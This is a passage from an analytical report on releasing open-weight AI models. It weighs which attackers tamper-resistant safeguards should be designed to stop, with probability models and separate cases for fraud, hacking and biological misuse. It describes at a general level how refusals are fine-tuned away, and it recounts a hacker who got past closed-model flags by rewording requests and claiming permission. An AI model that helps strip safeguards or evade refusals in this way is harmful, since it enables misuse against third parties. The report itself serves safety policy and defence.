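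Cost is a fair reason not to run these tests on the very largest models, since 40 attempts at fine-tuning a model with trillions of parameters would be expensive even for its developer. It doesn't justify skipping the small models that people modify most, because the *TamperBench* program is free and its creators have already used it on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Publishing the results doesn't have to help attackers either. Wallace and colleagues described their approach only in general terms and kept the modified models private, but still reported the attacker's profile, the scores and the main weaknesses of the test.

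## Choosing which attackers a safeguard should stop

If a developer sets a safeguard's design tier too low, a model can pass every test and still lose its safeguards within a week of release. If the tier is too high, no existing safeguard will pass, and the developer has to keep the weights private or ignore its own standard. There are serious arguments for at least four choices.

### Casual users

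The most modest aim is to stop people who won't go to much trouble. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, but their observation that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards is the main argument for this one. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works the argument out in a mathematical model of release decisions. The model assumes that sophisticated attackers can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model, so the safeguards only deter opportunists, who misuse a model when it is easy. Safeguards also obstruct some honest work, particularly the work of people defending computer systems. Leaving aside one-off losses, a removable safeguard is worth having if

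share of opportunistic misuse deterred × harm from that misuse > share of defensive work obstructed × value of that work + other benefits lost.

With Commey's illustrative values, in arbitrary units, the left side is 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.38. If each unit of defensive ability prevents one unit of harm, the right side is 0.13 × 1.5 + 0.06 = 0.26. The safeguard therefore passes, and would pass as long as it deterred at least 41 per cent of opportunistic misuse.

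A safeguard deters fewer people when others publish uncensored versions of the model. If half of the people it would have deterred download one of these versions instead, deterrence falls from 62 to 31 per cent and the safeguard does more harm than good. According to *Fool's Gold*, such versions appear within days of the release of essentially every popular model. Nobody knows how many opportunists look for them. Commey lists the number of attackers who depend on easy public access, and the harm they would do, among the quantities researchers have not yet measured.

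This position supports including refusals that barely inconvenience honest users, but it gives little reason to believe that a dangerous model is safe to publish.

### Individuals and small groups

A more ambitious developer might try to stop individuals and small groups but not states, which have other options. Several company policies describe attackers of this size. In Zhang's collection, Anthropic's policy mentions "individual users and relatively small teams" and Meta's mentions "small cells of low or moderate skill actors". Both policies also cover better-resourced attackers.

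The case for leaving states out of the attackers a safeguard should stop depends on their alternatives. Commey argues that if a state already has an adequate substitute, withholding a model doesn't hinder the state but may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, which means they need about a year on average. The chance that one of them still lacks a substitute after a year is then e^(−0.95), or about 39 per cent, and publication adds to what they have only in that case. Opportunists have hardly any other way to get a comparable model, so they gain almost its full benefit.

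But states differ in what they can build or buy. Zhang notes that Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, helping "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. So some governments might still benefit from a leading model.

This position also confuses the people who cause harm with the people who remove safeguards. A group's size helps predict whether it could carry out an attack, but it is a poor guide to whether the group could produce the model used in the attack, because a lone hobbyist can edit weights as well as a state's engineers can.

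### An expert with ample computing power

Nobody can recall published weights, so some people argue that developers should plan for the most capable attackers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) advise developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from a model by fine-tuning it. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published jointly by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, divides potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. They consider the interaction between these groups more important than any single group, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users.

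*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) goes further, recommending that developers publish the weights of advanced models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed. It also warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

If developers graded safeguards against this tier, every safeguard would fail. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of them, so a defence can at most make tampering onerous enough. Developers also have little reason to improve their safeguards if none can meet the standard.

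An expert attacker is more useful for measuring how dangerous a model is without its safeguards than for grading the safeguards. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss when it removed the model's refusals and tested the resulting version. If that version isn't dangerous enough to matter, the developer can publish the weights however weak the refusals are. Tse and colleagues apply the same idea in their "green zone", where a developer may release a model fully because the remaining risk is acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions.

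This approach depends on the testers finding nearly everything a later attacker could find. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but not that it is safe. A developer therefore needs a margin between what its experts achieve and what it considers unacceptable, especially because attackers will have better tools a year later.

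### Added risk over existing models

The fourth choice is to ask how much risk a release would add, and to rely on defences outside the model for the risk that remains. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines, an American AI company, assessed its Inkling models in 2026. The company fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with hacking or weapons beyond what other open-weight models already gave. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. It did not assume that the models would keep refusing harmful requests after release, and it concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

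Uren (2026) similarly argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments should concentrate on better cybersecurity, because keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

However, small increases in risk can accumulate. If ten successive releases each raise a risk by 5 per cent, the total rises by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though each release looks acceptable to a developer who compares it only with the one before. A developer can reduce this problem by also comparing its model with what was available on a fixed date, such as two years earlier.

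How much an open-weight model helps attackers can depend on which models it is compared with. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, but it set a new high for open-weight models on offensive hacking tasks. It therefore added nothing for attackers who could already misuse the closed models, but it was the best model available to those who couldn't get past the closed models' controls.

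Outside defences are also uncertain, as Bengio and colleagues find little evidence of how well most of them work against AI-related harm. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI doubts that defenders can keep up, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

Comparing a model with those already available is still useful, because withholding it achieves little if ten equivalents exist. But if every developer reasons that other companies' models are already unprotected, none has a reason to protect its own.

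### The most capable willing producer

When attackers share their results, this changes how much skill a safeguard must withstand, whichever attackers the developer hopes to stop. Suppose that all 1,055 known producers of uncensored models try to defeat a safeguard, that each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, and that anyone who succeeds publishes the result. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁵⁵, or about 99.5 per cent. To reduce this to about 10 per cent, the developer would have to reduce each producer's chance to 0.01 per cent.

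The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|
| All 1,055 try independently, each with a 0.5% chance | 99.5% |
| All 1,055 try independently, each with a 0.01% chance | 10% |
| Only 50 try, each with an independent 0.5% chance | 22% |
| One producer has a 90% chance and the others have none | 90% |
| There is a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, which would give each producer a 5% chance; without it, nobody can succeed | 10% |
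| Everyone uses the same method, which has a 0.5% chance of working | 0.5% |

In the fourth row, the average producer's chance of defeating the safeguard is less than 0.1 per cent. A test with 20 typical producers would probably find that none could defeat it, even though one person probably would.

The last two rows show the effect of correlation. Each producer's overall chance is still 0.5 per cent, as in the first row, but the producers tend to succeed or fail together, which makes it much less likely that anyone succeeds. Real attempts are correlated too, so if a safeguard does give each person a 0.5 per cent chance, the chance that anyone succeeds is lower than 99.5 per cent.

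Correlation is less reassuring over time. A method that works against one model may work against every model with the same safeguard, and people keep inventing new ones. If there is an independent 5 per cent chance each month that someone invents a method that defeats the safeguard, the chance that it fails within two years is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent.

The producer also has to be willing to share the modified model. OpenAI's engineers could strip the refusals from most open-weight models, but they are unlikely to publish the results for everyone. The relevant attacker is the most capable person who would publish them, whether for recognition, on principle or, as with Venice.ai's commission, for a customer. That person is less capable than the best team in the world but far more capable than the typical user.

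### When sharing matters less

Sharing matters less when a developer has filtered out knowledge and the material needed to restore it is scarce. If only ten producers have both the motive and the material, and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5 per cent instead of 99.5 per cent. This protection weakens if somebody publishes a suitable training set.

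Sharing also helps attackers less if nobody can tell whether a modified model works. Suppose people share 20 modified models, claiming that each has the missing knowledge restored, but only one does. A fraudster could try all 20 in an afternoon, but a would-be poisoner might need weeks of laboratory work to check a single answer. An expert who tested all 20 and identified the one that works would remove much of the difficulty for everyone else.

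Some makers, such as states and criminal sellers, have reasons to keep their models private. The design tier for these makers should be based on their own skill and resources. Keeping a model private limits harm less when the maker sells access to it, because one model can then serve thousands of customers.

### A procedure for each type of harm

A single design tier for a whole model hides these differences. A developer can instead go through the following steps for each type of harm:

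1. Identify who wants to cause the harm and would need the model's help. List separately the people who might remove the safeguard, since their motives may be harmless.
2. Find out what the first group can already download, including modified versions, and test whether it would serve them as well.
3. Consider what else they could use, such as jailbroken closed models, search engines or hired experts.
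4. Estimate what the safeguard would cost honest users, including people who defend against the same harm.
5. If one shared derivative would serve most attackers, set the tier at the most capable producer likely to publish it. If attackers would have to tamper for themselves, set it at the most capable of those who lack a good substitute.
6. If no safeguard meets that tier, decide whether to publish the weights as though the safeguard didn't exist. Then keep the safeguard only if the misuse it deters or delays justifies its cost.

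Steps 2 and 3 can end the search early. If attackers already have something just as good, even a perfect safeguard would prevent little harm.

### Fraud

There are many fraudsters, and most need only fluent, persuasive text in the right language. They can get it from any of thousands of downloadable uncensored models, or by asking a closed model for a payment reminder without mentioning that the debt is invented. A safeguard in one new model therefore hinders them very little.

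A safeguard against fraud could block many honest requests, because fraudulent messages look like ordinary ones. For example, if one in 1,000 requests for a persuasive message about money came from a fraudster, a model that refused 90 per cent of the fraudulent requests and 2 per cent of the honest ones would refuse about 22 honest requests for each fraudulent one.

Every fraudster can use the same derivative, so step 5 sets the tier at a skilled hobbyist, and refusals don't stop attackers at that tier. Step 6 is to decide whether the model would be acceptable without refusals. For fraud it usually will be, because the model adds so little to what fraudsters already have. The developer can still train the model to refuse blatant requests, which barely affects honest users, and describe this as a measure against casual misuse. Banks that check unusual payments are better placed to stop the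 rest, since they can see where the money is going.

### Cyberattack

People who want help with hacking range from beginners to intelligence services, and beginners may gain the most. Uren describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave vague instructions and carelessly edited his CV on the server he was attacking from. Both models were closed and had safeguards, but in more than 1,000 sessions GPT-5.2 flagged one usage-policy breach and Claude flagged nine. He reworded those requests and said he had permission.

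Open-weight models can do much of the same work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. One test was a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. At advertised prices, a long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a narrower task, the testers just asked again. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

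Refusals here also hinder defenders, who make the same requests as attackers. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, commercial models refused to analyse records that contained real attack commands. Commey suggests that organisations responsible for critical systems keep a vetted model of their own for such emergencies.

For a model no better at hacking than existing open-weight ones, the answer is much the same as for fraud. For a model that is clearly better, the main decision is when to release it rather than which attacker its refusals should stop. This is because hobbyists will soon publish a version without refusals, and filtering out hacking knowledge has so far removed only a little of the ability.

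A developer can give selected defenders access first. Commey calculates the chance that they finish protecting their systems before attackers get a substitute and before the public release:

chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here 1/μ is the average time defenders need, 1/λ is the average time attackers need to find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start, all in years. With Commey's illustrative values, defenders need about five months and attackers just over a year, so a six-month head start succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. If defenders need two years, as a hospital with old equipment might, the chance of success falls to 18 per cent. A head start could therefore work well for large software companies and still leave Papadatos's hospital exposed.

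### Biological misuse

Very few people want to make a biological weapon, but the possible harm is so large that small changes in probability matter. Reducing the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by one in 10,000 prevents an average of ten deaths a year. The people of most concern have enough skill to use a model's help but could not build a weapon without it.

SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web. Such tasks also have legitimate purposes, so this doesn't show that the model could guide someone through making a weapon. But if a new model refused these tasks, an attacker could easily use GLM-5.2 instead. The stronger reason to protect a new model is therefore any biological ability it has that older models lack.

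Filtering training data is more promising than refusals. Thinking Machines suggests that much dangerous biology depends on specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents, though a model that reasons well enough might work some of them out. Filtering also makes a model less useful to honest researchers, since the *Deep Ignorance* filter removed many harmless documents too, as Casper and colleagues note. Developers could partly make up for this by offering vetted biologists an unfiltered model that stays on the company's servers.

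Someone who restores the missing knowledge for an attack has good reason to keep quiet about it, so the tier can be based on the attackers' own skill and resources. A reasonable choice would be a group of up to a dozen people, including a competent biologist and an engineer who can fine-tune large models, with several hundred thousand dollars and six months. Such a group is far more capable than a hobbyist but less capable than a wealthy state. Stopping it is also a far more demanding standard than withstanding the 17-hour attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, so no developer can yet claim on public evidence that filtering meets that standard.

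The developer should therefore have experts try to restore the knowledge before release. If the restored model would help such a group substantially more than existing open-weight models do, the developer should keep the weights private. Other defences are necessary in either case. For example, Bengio and colleagues list having DNA manufacturers check each order for dangerous sequences. This would hinder an attacker whichever model they had used.

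### Signs that should reopen the choice

After a release, a developer can still change its plans for the next model, warn defenders and ask hubs to act. Commey proposes that new foreign models, a large fall in running costs, the observed removal of safeguards or a failure to deliver promised defences should each trigger a review. These triggers are more useful if the developer specifies beforehand what would count. For example:

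- Somebody publishes a derivative that answers most of the developer's test requests and keeps at least 90 per cent of the original's general ability. For refusals this will probably happen within days, so the sign to watch for is that it happens sooner, or to a larger model, than the developer assumed.
- Experts confirm that a modified model has regained knowledge that the developer filtered out. One confirmed case matters more than a hundred new uncensored models.
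- A tool starts to automate a step that the developer had assumed would need an expert.
- A model becomes much easier to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, which keeps most hobbyists from running it at home. A compressed version that ran well on one machine would bring in many more people.
- Closed-model companies tighten their controls, which could push more attackers towards open-weight models.
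- Investigators find a privately modified model on the computers of a criminal or terrorist group that the developer had assumed could not make one.

Because developers can't observe private use, Tse and colleagues suggest that developers test derivatives posted on public hubs and look for new kinds of abuse on comparable hosted services. They also recommend periodic reviews of the combined effect of many releases, because no single trigger would detect it.

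A review can also lead to fewer restrictions. If a better open-weight model appears without a given safeguard, the safeguard may no longer prevent enough harm to justify the burden it places on honest users. Thinking Machines similarly argues that a model a company holds back today may become safe enough to publish once defences have improved.
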